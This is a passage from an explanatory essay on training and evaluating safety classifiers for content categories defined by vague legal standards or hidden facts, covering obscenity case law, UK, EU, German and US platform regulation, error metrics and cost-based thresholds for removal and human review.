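# Building safety classifiers for categories defined by vague legal standards

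## Vague legal standards, hidden facts and how a classifier works

A safety classifier is a model that gives each item of content a score for belonging to an unwanted category, so that a system can block, hide or report items that score high. Social media platforms run classifiers on the posts and images that users upload, and AI companies run them on the messages that chatbots receive and send. Many of the categories come from the law. Some, such as obscenity and incitement to hatred, have loose legal definitions. Others depend on facts such as a person's age or consent, which an image or text may not show. In both cases, it can be hard to tell whether an item belongs in the category, which makes it hard to train a classifier or count its mistakes.

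Justice Potter Stewart made the best-known remark on loose definitions in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). An Ohio court had fined Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, for possessing and showing *Les Amants*, a French film with an explicit love scene. Stewart voted to overturn the conviction because he thought the Constitution allowed criminal punishment only for "hard-core pornography". He declined to define that phrase and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and this film was not it. He was describing only hard-core pornography, though people often quote the sentence as a test for obscenity in general.

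His colleagues offered no better definition. Six of the nine justices voted to reverse, but no more than two justices signed any one opinion. Justice Brennan judged the film by a national standard. Chief Justice Warren, dissenting, doubted that anyone could prove such a standard existed, and asked who could define hard-core pornography any more clearly than obscenity. Justice Harlan, also dissenting, thought the result depends on how the material "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges". If the votes are treated as labels from nine expert annotators, they split six to three, but two of the six carry no information about this film, because Justices Black and Douglas would have reversed any conviction for showing a film.

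A majority finally agreed on a test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Before that, the Court had disposed of 31 cases by reversing convictions summarily whenever at least five justices, each applying a separate test, found the material protected. Under the *Miller* test a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions, which lawyers call prongs:

1. Prurient appeal: the average person, applying the community's present standards, would find that the whole work appeals to a prurient interest in sex (a "shameful or morbid" one, in the words of the California statute at issue).
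2. Patent offensiveness: the work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
3. Lack of value: the work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Court held that the relevant community is the one where the trial takes place, and that the jury need not apply a national standard. Higher courts can still reverse a jury's verdict, however. UMKC School of Law's *Regulation of Obscenity* cites *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), in which the justices unanimously overturned a conviction for showing the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge*.

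Community standards govern only two of the three prongs. *Pope et al. v. Illinois* (1987), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned two attendants at adult bookstores who had sold magazines to the police. The trial judges had told the juries to assess the magazines as ordinary adults across Illinois would. The Court held that this instruction was proper for prurient appeal and patent offensiveness but unconstitutional for value. For value, the jury must consider whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, even if only a minority of the population does. Justice Scalia joined the opinion but doubted that anyone can assess literary or artistic value objectively, at least "in the cases that matter".

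Under *Pope*, a survey of local residents could in principle settle whether a work is patently offensive, but not whether it has serious value, because the Court held that the majority may be wrong about value. A single "obscene" label in a dataset therefore mixes a report of what a community thinks with a judgment about what a hypothetical reasonable person would think.

### Standards and rules

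Legal scholars call a test of this kind a standard and contrast it with a rule. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule as a test that attaches a fixed legal result to one or more triggering facts. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule because only the speed matters. A law against driving "faster than is reasonable" would be a standard because a judge would have to apply a general principle to the road, the weather and the traffic. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, distinguishes the two by when the outcome is fixed, which is before the event for a rule and afterwards for a standard. His examples include the minimum age of 35 for a U.S. president as a rule and the ban on "unconscionable" contracts as a standard. From here on, "legal standard" means a legal test that calls for case-by-case judgment, and "rule" means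 one that a person can apply mechanically, such as "under 18".

Most laws fall somewhere between rules and standards. The *Miller* test requires state law to list the sexual conduct it covers, which is close to a rule, but leaves the jury to decide whether a depiction is patently offensive. Precedent can also make a standard more like a rule. In Korobkin's example, a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court finds that an apartment without heat fails the test, and later courts treat the lack of heat as decisive in itself. But what a standard covers can also change over time. In *Jacobellis*, Brennan quoted Judge Learned Hand's 1913 statement that words like "obscene" do not "embalm the precise morals of an age or place". Labels from twenty years ago may therefore be wrong today even if the statute is the same.

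The choice between rules and standards depends partly on cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Korobkin notes that rules are therefore cheaper when the same dispute comes up often. A content filter is an extreme case of this, so companies have a strong reason to turn a legal standard into written instructions that annotators can follow quickly, such as "mark any image with visible genitals". But rules cover both too much and too little. That instruction would catch the illustrated medical textbook that the Court in *Miller* gave as an example of explicit material with serious value, and it would miss an obscene story with no pictures. A classifier trained on the resulting labels reproduces the instruction, including its departures from the law.

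### Disagreement and missing information

A clear rule can still be hard to apply if it depends on a hidden fact, meaning a fact that decides whether content is unlawful but that nobody can read off the content. "Under 18" leaves nothing to judgment, and whether a person meets it has a right answer, but a photograph of a young adult does not show the person's date of birth. With a vague legal standard, by contrast, people can see the same content and still disagree about it, as the justices who watched *Les Amants* did in *Jacobellis*.

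Philosophers draw a similar line between two kinds of borderline case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a boy is a *relative* borderline case of "obese" if people cannot tell by looking at him, but the question is clear and a better method, such as calculating his body mass index, might answer it. He is an *absolute* borderline case only if no possible inquiry could settle the matter, because the question itself is incomplete. Muchmore similarly separates uncertainty about facts in the world from uncertainty about how a judge, jury or agency will apply the law to them, though he does not intend a sharp division.

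Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that vague questions do have answers, because a word like "child" has an exact boundary which we cannot know. If they are right, vagueness is also a kind of ignorance. That would make little difference to someone building a filter, since no measurement would reveal the boundary. The builder needs to know whether more evidence would help. A birth certificate settles how old someone is, but a sharper copy of the film would not have made Brennan and Warren agree, and only a decision by someone with the authority to make it could settle the case.

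The table below applies the distinction to six legal categories. Details vary between countries, and the entries give the usual sticking points.

| Category | What is vague | What is hidden | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | Prurient appeal, patent offensiveness, serious value | Little in the work itself | Vague standard |
| Incitement to hatred | How far words must go to count as incitement or hatred | The speaker's intent, the likely audience | Both |
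| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Whether some images of nude children are sexual | The age of the person shown | Mostly hidden fact |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Which images count as intimate | Whether the person agreed to the sharing | Mostly hidden fact |
| Defamation | Whether the words state a fact, and whether they harm a reputation | Whether the statement is true, what the speaker knew | Both |
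| Fair use (a U.S. exception to copyright) | How to weigh several factors against each other | Whether the user has a licence, the effect on sales | Mostly vague standard |

Fair use is an example of what Korobkin calls a multi-factor balancing test. Under such a test, the judge knows which facts are relevant but has to decide how much weight to give each one, so Korobkin places it on the standard side of the spectrum.

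### From labelled examples to an action

To build a classifier, developers first collect examples and have annotators label them, with 1 for an item in the category and 0 for an item outside it. An annotator may be a person or another model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its scores, which run from 0 to 1, move towards the labels. A common measure of how far a score *s* lies from a label *y* is the log loss:

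loss = −[*y* ln *s* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)]

An item with label 1 adds 0.11 to the loss if the classifier scores it 0.9 and 2.30 if the classifier scores it 0.1, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the training set holds a hundred images that the classifier cannot tell apart, and 30 of them have label 1. A score of 0.3 gives the lowest average loss on those images. In general, a well-trained classifier's score approaches the share of positive labels among items it cannot tell apart.

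That share can arise in two ways. Perhaps 30 in 100 annotators find a certain kind of joke hateful, or perhaps 30 in 100 people who look a certain way are under 18. The output is 0.3 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the standard is vague or a fact is hidden. For the vague case, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* models the word "tall" with a cut-off that varies around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, instead of a fixed one. Even when a man's height is known exactly, the chance that he counts as tall follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 16% at 175 cm to 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm.

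Someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Where to put it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Many systems have several thresholds. A platform might delete posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.6 and 0.95, the review band, to a human moderator. It could also hide a post from minors, stop recommending it, or report it to the authorities, which the law sometimes requires. The edges of the review band are as arbitrary as a single threshold, so the band does not remove the problem of drawing a line. Philosophers use the term higher-order vagueness for this problem, in which it can be unclear whether a case is borderline.

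Chatbot filters follow the same steps at different points. One classifier may score the user's message before the chatbot answers, and another may score the answer, sometimes as it is being written so that the system can stop it partway. The system usually refuses or cuts off the reply, because there is little time for human review while the user waits. A platform can also look at an account's history, and a person shown in an intimate image can report that they did not consent, which the image alone doesn't show. A chatbot filter often has only the conversation, including whatever the user claims about their purpose.

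### Counting the errors

Evaluators test a classifier by comparing its decisions with reference labels, which they treat as correct. The table below shows an invented test on 10,000 posts.

| | Reference label: in the category | Reference label: not in the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 198 lawful posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 20 unlawful posts that it missed are false negatives. Prevalence is the share of all items that belong to the category, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, here 80 out of 278, or 29%. Precision is low even though the classifier flags only 2% of lawful posts, because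 lawful posts outnumber unlawful ones 99 to 1. If prevalence were 10% and the classifier made errors at the same rates, precision would be 82%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. This classifier labels 97.8% of the posts correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would label 99% correctly.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Calibration is a separate property. If a classifier is calibrated, about 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 belong to the category. A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. One that gave every post in this test a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, because 1% of the posts belong to the category, but it could not distinguish those posts from the rest.

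Kappa measures agreement between annotators after a correction for chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall rate of positive labels but assigned them at random, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose the same table recorded the labels of two annotators, one in the rows and the other in the columns. They would agree on 97.8% of posts, but they would agree on 96.3% by chance alone, mostly because both say "no" nearly all the time. Kappa is therefore only 0.41.

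All the figures for the classifier depend on the reference labels, which vague standards and hidden facts make unreliable in different ways. Under a vague standard, a new and equally careful panel of annotators might place 60 of the 198 false positives inside the category and change no other labels. Precision would then rise from 29% to 50% and recall from 80% to 88%, even though the classifier had not changed. A low kappa between the panels would at least show that the figures were unreliable.

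A hidden fact may give no such warning. Suppose the category is sexual images of people under 18, and 30 of the images in the "not flagged, not in the category" cell show 17-year-olds whom every annotator took for adults. Because the annotators agree on those images, kappa doesn't show the error, and measured recall stays at 80%. The classifier has actually caught 80 of 130 unlawful images, or 62%.

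## What laws and courts ask of a filter

A court can question witnesses, order people to hand over documents and spend months deciding whether a single post is unlawful. A platform must decide this for millions of posts, usually with little evidence beyond the posts themselves. Lawmakers and judges have therefore adapted legal tests so that platforms can apply them. They have lowered the certainty required, replaced facts that nobody can see with appearances or a victim's complaint, turned vague standards into numerical limits, and confined automatic removal to obvious cases. Each change makes the work of moderators and classifiers easier by allowing mistakes that a court would try to avoid.

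### Lowering the certainty required

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take down illegal content on weaker evidence than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. Under section 192, a platform must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. The platform must use all relevant information reasonably available to it. What counts as reasonably available depends partly on the platform's size and on whether people or automated systems make the judgement.

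Almost all the offences on the Act's priority list have a mental element, such as intent, recklessness, dishonesty or knowledge. The *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explains how platforms can infer it. Ofcom accepts that platforms will never reach firm conclusions about some users' state of mind, and asks only for a reasonable inference from what the platforms know. The visible signs used to infer state of mind differ between offences.

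| Offence | How a platform may infer the state of mind | How it should treat defences |
|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing an indecent image of a child | From the fact that someone posted it | Assume that none applies without very strong evidence; the user's own statement is not enough |
| Abusive behaviour likely to cause fear or alarm (Scotland) | From the likely effect on a reasonable person | Use common sense about whether the behaviour was reasonable, for example as a reply to abuse |
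| Abusive behaviour likely to cause harassment or distress | From how obviously abusive the post is and how widely it reaches | Ask whether the conduct was reasonable; political or religious meaning counts in the user's favour |

The test for indecent images of children gives almost no weight to the user's state of mind. For abusive posts, platforms still have to judge state of mind from the wording and audience, and Ofcom gives no examples of illegal posts for these offences because context matters so much. The same threatening words may be a crime or a joke between friends. When one user reposts another's content, the platform has to consider the reposter's state of mind, so two identical posts can have different legal status even though a classifier that reads only the text must give them the same score.

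Missing context affects the two parts of the section 192 test in opposite ways. If a platform cannot tell what a user meant, it may lack grounds to infer intent, and the post stays up. The post comes down, however, if the platform cannot tell whether the user had a defence, because it then has no grounds to infer one. For example, someone who insulted a person in reply to abuse on another website may have acted reasonably, but a filter that receives only the insult has no evidence of the earlier abuse.

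The lower bar lets platforms remove unlawful posts that a prosecutor could never prove unlawful, but it also leads them to remove more lawful ones. The Act gives no percentage for "reasonable grounds". If a platform read the phrase as "more likely than not" and removed a hundred posts that each had a 60% chance of being unlawful, it would remove about 40 lawful posts. An annotator who marks a post "illegal" under section 192 is recording that there are reasonable grounds to infer that the post is illegal, so the label can be correct even if a court would acquit the author.

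Ofcom defends the arrangement by arguing that a platform's decision has no criminal consequences for the user, and that platforms have no power to collect all the relevant evidence. It admits that they cannot judge correctly every time. Graham Smith, a technology lawyer, criticises the arrangement in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025). He argues that for many offences, information from outside the platform can separate guilt from innocence, so decisions made without it become arbitrary.

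A platform can also avoid applying the legal test. Ofcom treats a platform as meeting its removal duty if its terms ban everything the law bans and it enforces them properly. A site that forbids all nudity, for example, does not have to decide whether an image is indecent or what the uploader intended. A broader ban makes the classifier's category much simpler to define, but users lose the lawful content it covers. Ofcom encourages platforms to consider the effect on users' expression, but it cannot make them carry content they do not want.

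### Replacing a hidden fact with appearance

Age is the hidden fact that lawmakers have most often replaced with a visible one, which is how old the person looks. An EU directive of 2011 on child sexual abuse defined the banned material to include sexual images of "any person appearing to be a child". This helped prosecutors bring cases when the victim had not been identified. But the directive let each member state decide whether to punish people for such images when the person shown was in fact 18 or older.

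In the UK, Ofcom asks platforms to judge age from both appearance and other evidence. If there is no hard evidence of age and a reasonable person would assume from someone's looks that they are under 18, the platform should treat the image as showing a child. Captions and comments count too. If appearance leaves the person's age unclear, a platform may rely on an age check, the person's own report that they were under 18, or account information. It may also rely on someone else's report, unless an age check or the person shown contradicts it. Account information no longer counts if the person has used the service for more than 18 years.

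The person in a wholly computer-generated image has no actual age, so appearance is the only basis for judging whether the image shows a child. UK law treats a realistic generated image as showing a child if that is the main impression it gives, even if some of the body's features are adult.

With appearance as the test, annotators can label images without identity documents. But "looks under 18 to a reasonable person" is itself a legal standard, and careful people may disagree about who meets it, even though each person's actual age is a fact. Adults who look young may have lawful images removed, and 17-year-olds who look older get less protection. In the previous section's invented test, annotators took thirty 17-year-olds for adults. A definition based on appearance alone would exclude those thirty from the category, which would raise the classifier's true recall without benefiting the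 children in the images.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Congress's ban on sexual images that "appear to be" of a minor, including images made without any real child. The government argued that realistic fakes would make it harder to prosecute people who abuse real children, because defendants could claim that their images were computer-generated. The Court replied that the ban covered speech that recorded no crime and created no victims in its production, and that it could reach serious films about teenage sexuality. The strength of both arguments depends on how common it is for generated images to be indistinguishable from real ones, and this has become far more common since 2002.

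### Letting a complaint supply consent

An image's appearance doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication, so the US Take It Down Act of 2025 relies on that person to report it. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to offer a way to request removal. The person shown, or someone acting for them, identifies the image, signs the request and states a good-faith belief that the publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

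This leaves the platform with questions that software can help answer, such as whether the image is intimate and where copies of it are. Supporters of the Act pointed to Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her that stayed on Snapchat for months. Under the Act, she would not have needed to prove anything in court before the pictures came down.

A removal request is an unproven claim. The Act does not require platforms to hear from the uploader before removing an image, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, so leaving an image up carries more legal risk than taking it down. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that had long campaigned to make such publication a crime, opposed the removal procedure because it expected misuse. For example, a rival could target an adult performer's lawful work. The procedure also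 misses images when the people shown do not know the images are online, and the duty to find identical copies may not cover altered ones.

British policy also starts from victims' reports but reuses each report across services. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommends hash matching, in which software turns a known image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares new uploads with it. Ofcom recommends using a database such as StopNCII, which collects hashes from people who fear someone will share their images. Ofcom expected the measure to take effect in autumn 2026. New legislation would also require removal within 48 hours.

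A hash match shows that someone has reported the image, but the report may be wrong. Under Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse*, a platform may need a person to check whether an image is intimate the first time it matches an unverified hash. The reviewer can see whether the image shows nudity or sex, but must largely trust the report that it was shared without consent.

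### Replacing a standard with numbers

For copyright filters, applying a vague legal standard is harder than establishing the facts. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they try to get a licence and make best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Matching software can detect a song in a video, but it cannot reliably identify quotation, caricature, parody or pastiche, which the directive protects.

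Germany's copyright act for platforms (UrhDaG), in force since August 2021, handles short extracts with numbers. A use counts as minor if it makes little or no money and stays within one of these limits:

- 15 seconds of a film or video
- 15 seconds of an audio track
- 160 characters of text
- 125 kilobytes for a photograph or graphic

The upload must also combine the extract with other content and use less than half of the original work, though it may use a whole image. If it meets these conditions, the act presumes that the use is lawful, and the platform must leave the upload online at least until someone has decided a complaint from the copyright owner. The platform must also pay authors for such uses.

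Longer extracts may still be lawful. If the software would block one, the platform must tell the user, who can mark the upload as a permitted use. The same presumption then applies if the extract is less than half of the work and the user has added other content. A human must decide any complaint within a week. Copyright owners whom the platform has found trustworthy can have an upload blocked during the complaint, but only if a person on their side has checked it and leaving it up would seriously harm sales.

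The limits make the filter's behaviour predictable, but they let through some infringing content, such as twelve seconds of a film pasted into an unrelated video without quotation or parody. They can also hold up lawful content. A critic who quotes 40 seconds of a song may lose the upload if she does not understand the warning or is afraid to declare that her use is legal.

The 15-second limit has no basis in copyright theory. The German justice ministry's first draft, in 2020, set limits of 20 seconds, 1,000 characters and 250 kilobytes, and would have made uses within them lawful outright. Copyright owners objected that EU law contained no general exception for small extracts, and the final act has lower limits and only a rebuttable presumption that such uses are lawful. The limit for pictures is the oddest, because file size depends on compression and is a poor measure of how much of a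 photograph someone has copied. Fifteen seconds can also contain most of what is valuable in a work, such as the winning goal in a football match, so the act lets copyright owners suspend the presumption during a live broadcast.

The presumption decides only what happens while a dispute is open. A court can still apply the ordinary law of parody afterwards, so Germany can give filters a rule to follow without changing the legal standard that judges use.

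### Confining automation to clear cases

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017 allowed, at least on paper, for both vague standards and hidden facts. It covered 22 categories of criminal content, including hate speech, according to CNTI's *Addressing "Lawful but Awful" Content* (2026). When users complained, large platforms had 24 hours to remove "clearly illegal" content and seven days to remove other illegal content. Platforms could take longer if the decision depended on facts, such as whether a claim was false, and could then ask the user for an explanation. They could also refer hard cases to an independent body.

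CNTI repeats the main criticism of NetzDG, that steep fines gave platforms strong incentives to remove lawful content. The fines went up to €50 million, and the act had no matching fine for wrongful removal. Its defenders answered that it created no new speech crimes and punished only systematic failures, so a platform did not risk a fine for each honest mistake. But moderators may disagree about whether a post is clearly incitement, and the act's 24-hour limit left them little time to decide.

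Germany repealed nearly all of NetzDG in May 2024, when its law implementing the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect. The DSA has no 24-hour limit. A user's notice gives a platform knowledge of illegal content, and so exposes it to liability, only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The DSA also requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms to undergo independent audits every year.

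In 2019, the EU Court of Justice applied a similar idea to filters in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18). A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then a leader of the Austrian Greens, a "lousy traitor of the people" and a "corrupt oaf". After the Austrian courts found the comment unlawful, they asked whether they could order Facebook to remove repetitions of it. EU law forbade any general duty to monitor users' posts, but the Court held that an order may cover identical posts, whoever writes them, and equivalent posts whose message is essentially unchanged. The order must specify what to look for, such as the person's name, and differences in wording must not require the platform to make an independent assessment.

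In this scheme, a judge decides the vague question once, and software searches for copies of the statement ruled unlawful. The victim does not have to sue over every repetition, but newly worded insults get through because no judge has ruled on them. The scheme is weak on context, because a newspaper article that quotes the insult to report the judgment contains the same name and words, as may a post that criticises the original author. Software that follows the order mechanically would remove both, although no court has found them unlawful.

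In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duties in the copyright directive. In its 2022 judgment, the Court agreed that platforms would in practice have to use automatic filters and that this restricted freedom of expression. It upheld the duties because the directive also prohibits platforms from blocking lawful uploads and gives users a right to complain. But it held that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms therefore don't have to block an upload if they would need to make an independent assessment to establish that it is unlawful, for example by deciding whether a parody exception applies.

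The disadvantage for copyright owners is that some infringing uploads appear online and stay there until the owners send a notice. The judgment protects users more than a complaints procedure alone would, because the Court did not think it enough to block lawful posts first and restore them later. A developer can learn from the judgment that parody needs more care than exact copying. But the Court gave no error rate at which a filter becomes adequate, so the developer can't tell whether blocking one lawful upload in a thousand would be acceptable.

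### Ofcom's criteria for accuracy

The DSA, like the older EU law, bars governments from imposing general monitoring duties on platforms. The UK has gone the other way, as Smith notes. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that larger platforms should use "proactive technology", meaning automated systems that look for illegal content before anyone complains, for CSAM, grooming, fraud and the encouragement of suicide. A platform would have to set up the technology to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". In choosing that balance it would take account of:

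- the risk of harm on the service, including the prevalence of the illegal content
- the proportion of detected content that is a false positive
- how well its other checks catch false positives
- for CSAM and grooming, the importance of not sending false reports to the National Crime Agency

People would review "an appropriate proportion" of what the technology detects, starting with items more likely to be false positives. The draft set no minimum precision or recall and no maximum for false positives.

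Smith's main objection is that human rights law allows restrictions on speech only if people can foresee how they will work, and he thinks no user could predict what a platform would block under these criteria. Two similar platforms could choose very different thresholds and both comply. Ofcom itself expected "significant variation in impact on users' freedom of expression between services". Smith also notes that the technology would give a platform only "reason to suspect" illegality, which is weaker than the "reasonable grounds to infer" that section 192 requires. A second check would have to meet that higher standard, and for much of the content that check could be another automated system.

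Ofcom answered that the right balance depends on the harm and the service. One platform may aim for high recall and rely on moderators to catch the false positives, while another may need high precision because it has few moderators or because mistakes would hurt its users more. A single number would suit neither platform well. Smith concedes that Ofcom has to keep the results foreseeable without prescribing technology too closely, but he doubts that it can do both. In the previous section's terms, Ofcom had written a standard for error rates, and Smith wanted something closer to a rule.

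A separate set of accuracy requirements applies when Ofcom orders a platform to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual abuse. Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) also names no maximum error rate. Developers answer questions about their technology, and assessors give each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 for missing or misleading evidence. If a fraction *r* of the answers earns 5 points and the rest earn 1, then

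score = 100 × [5*r* + (1 − *r*)] / 5 = 20 + 80*r*

The technology must score at least 80 on performance metrics, which in this case requires robust evidence for three quarters of the answers. It must score at least 40 on each of the other objectives, which requires robust evidence for a quarter of the answers. The results must show that the tool can detect the content, but most of the points are for how well the developer has documented its testing. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing in favour of this approach.

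The two sets of requirements also mention different error measures. The draft minimum standards refer to the false positive rate, which is the share of lawful items that the technology flags. The 2025 criteria refer to the share of flagged items that are lawful. In the previous section's invented test, these figures are 2% and 71%, so a developer could make the tool look very accurate by reporting only the first.

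One respondent in Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses* wanted terrorism content treated separately, as it lacks standard definitions and needs review in context. The draft standards nevertheless apply the same scoring to terrorism and child sexual abuse content. The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

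In November 2026 Ofcom narrowed its plans for proactive technology. Its *Online Safety* (2026) recommends tools that detect previously unknown CSAM images and postpones proposals for a broader range of harms until a consultation in spring 2027. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom dropped automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images. Ofcom's guidance also leaves less to infer about these images than about any other category, since platforms can judge age by appearance, infer state of mind from the act of posting and assume that no defence applies.

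The new rules cover only content that users share publicly and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Before the decision, experts quoted in TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* warned that more monitoring would set a dangerous precedent and do "little to protect children". Ofcom can still order a platform to scan private messages for child sexual abuse, but only with accredited technology, and by mid-November it had not announced accrediting any.

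## Theory: error costs, thresholds and the limits of a perfect classifier

Ofcom asks platforms to balance precision against recall but doesn't tell them how to calculate the balance. Platforms can calculate it using decision theory if the classifier's scores are calibrated and someone specifies how bad each kind of mistake is. The best threshold then follows from simple algebra. Similar algebra shows where a classifier must fail, however well its developers train it.

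### The threshold that minimises cost

Let *p* be an item's score, *C*_FP the cost of a false positive and *C*_FN the cost of a false negative. If the system flags the item, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the item is lawful, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. If the system leaves the item alone, the expected cost is *p* × *C*_FN. Flagging is cheaper when *p* × *C*_FN exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, which rearranges to

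*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

Suppose removing a lawful post is four times as bad as leaving up an unlawful one. The threshold is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If missing an unlawful item is nineteen times as bad as flagging a lawful one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 0.05, and most of the items just above it are lawful. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the formula and gives an example of a low threshold, in which a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

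The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the ratio can be calculated from the threshold. A platform with a threshold of *t* acts as if a false positive were *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a false negative. A threshold of 0.95 implies a ratio of 19. Reading the UK's "reasonable grounds to infer" as "more likely than not" sets the threshold at 0.5 and implies a ratio of 1, which treats removing lawful speech as exactly as bad as missing an offence.

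Each cost is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for the same item. If thousands of people have already seen an intimate image, removal cannot undo the harm already done, so *C*_FN covers only the further harm that removal would prevent. Costs can also vary between items. In Elkan's card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses the bank $20 if it is legitimate, because the refusal annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

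When a post has a larger audience, leaving it up does more harm if it is unlawful, and removing it does more harm if it is lawful. If both harms grow in proportion to the audience, audience size alone doesn't justify a lower threshold for removal.

### When to pay for a human review

A platform can also send the item to a person, at a cost of *r* per item. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Review is cheaper than leaving the item up when *r* is less than *p* × *C*_FN, and cheaper than removing it when *r* is less than (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. The review band therefore runs

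from *r* / *C*_FN to 1 − *r* / *C*_FP

With *C*_FN = 20, *C*_FP = 10 and *r* = 1, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.90. Without reviewers, the platform would use a single threshold of 0.33. The band narrows as the review cost *r* rises, and in this example it vanishes when *r* reaches about 6.7.

If both kinds of mistake cost 1, the band runs from *r* to 1 − *r*. Statisticians call this special case Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. With a review cost of 0.2, the decision depends only on whether *p* is below 0.2, above 0.8 or in between. An item is treated the same whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so a developer with limited time should check calibration around the edges of the band first.

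Real reviewers make mistakes. If they get one item in ten wrong in the first example, whatever the item's score, the band shrinks from 0.05–0.90 to about 0.11–0.73, because near the edges the classifier's own decision is now the better choice. For a hidden fact such as consent, review helps only if the moderator can find out something new, for example by contacting the person shown.

### Rare violations

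Suppose a platform receives a million items, of which 100 are unlawful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and flags only 0.1% of lawful items. It catches 90 unlawful items, but it also flags about 1,000 lawful ones, so its precision is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. The same classifier looks far better where violations are more common:

| Unlawful items per million | True positives | False positives | Precision |
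|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |

To reach 90% precision in the top row without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate to one lawful item in 100,000.

A filter with low precision can still be worth using if false negatives cost much more than false positives. If a false negative costs 20 and a false positive costs 1, the filter in the top row has a total cost of 1,200 (1,000 false positives and 10 false negatives), compared with 2,000 for doing nothing. If a false positive costs 4 and a false negative costs 1, the filter costs 4,010 and doing nothing costs 100, so the platform should switch the filter off or raise its threshold.

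The top row can also be used to check calibration. If scores are calibrated on a platform's own traffic, precision cannot fall below the threshold, because every flagged item has at least that chance of being unlawful. If a platform sets a threshold of 0.8 and finds a precision of 8%, its scores are far too high. One likely cause is a training set in which half the examples are unlawful. Developers often assemble such sets because real violations are scarce.

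Elkan proves a formula that corrects for this. If *b* is the prevalence in the training data and *b*′ the prevalence in real traffic, the corrected probability *p*′ satisfies

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

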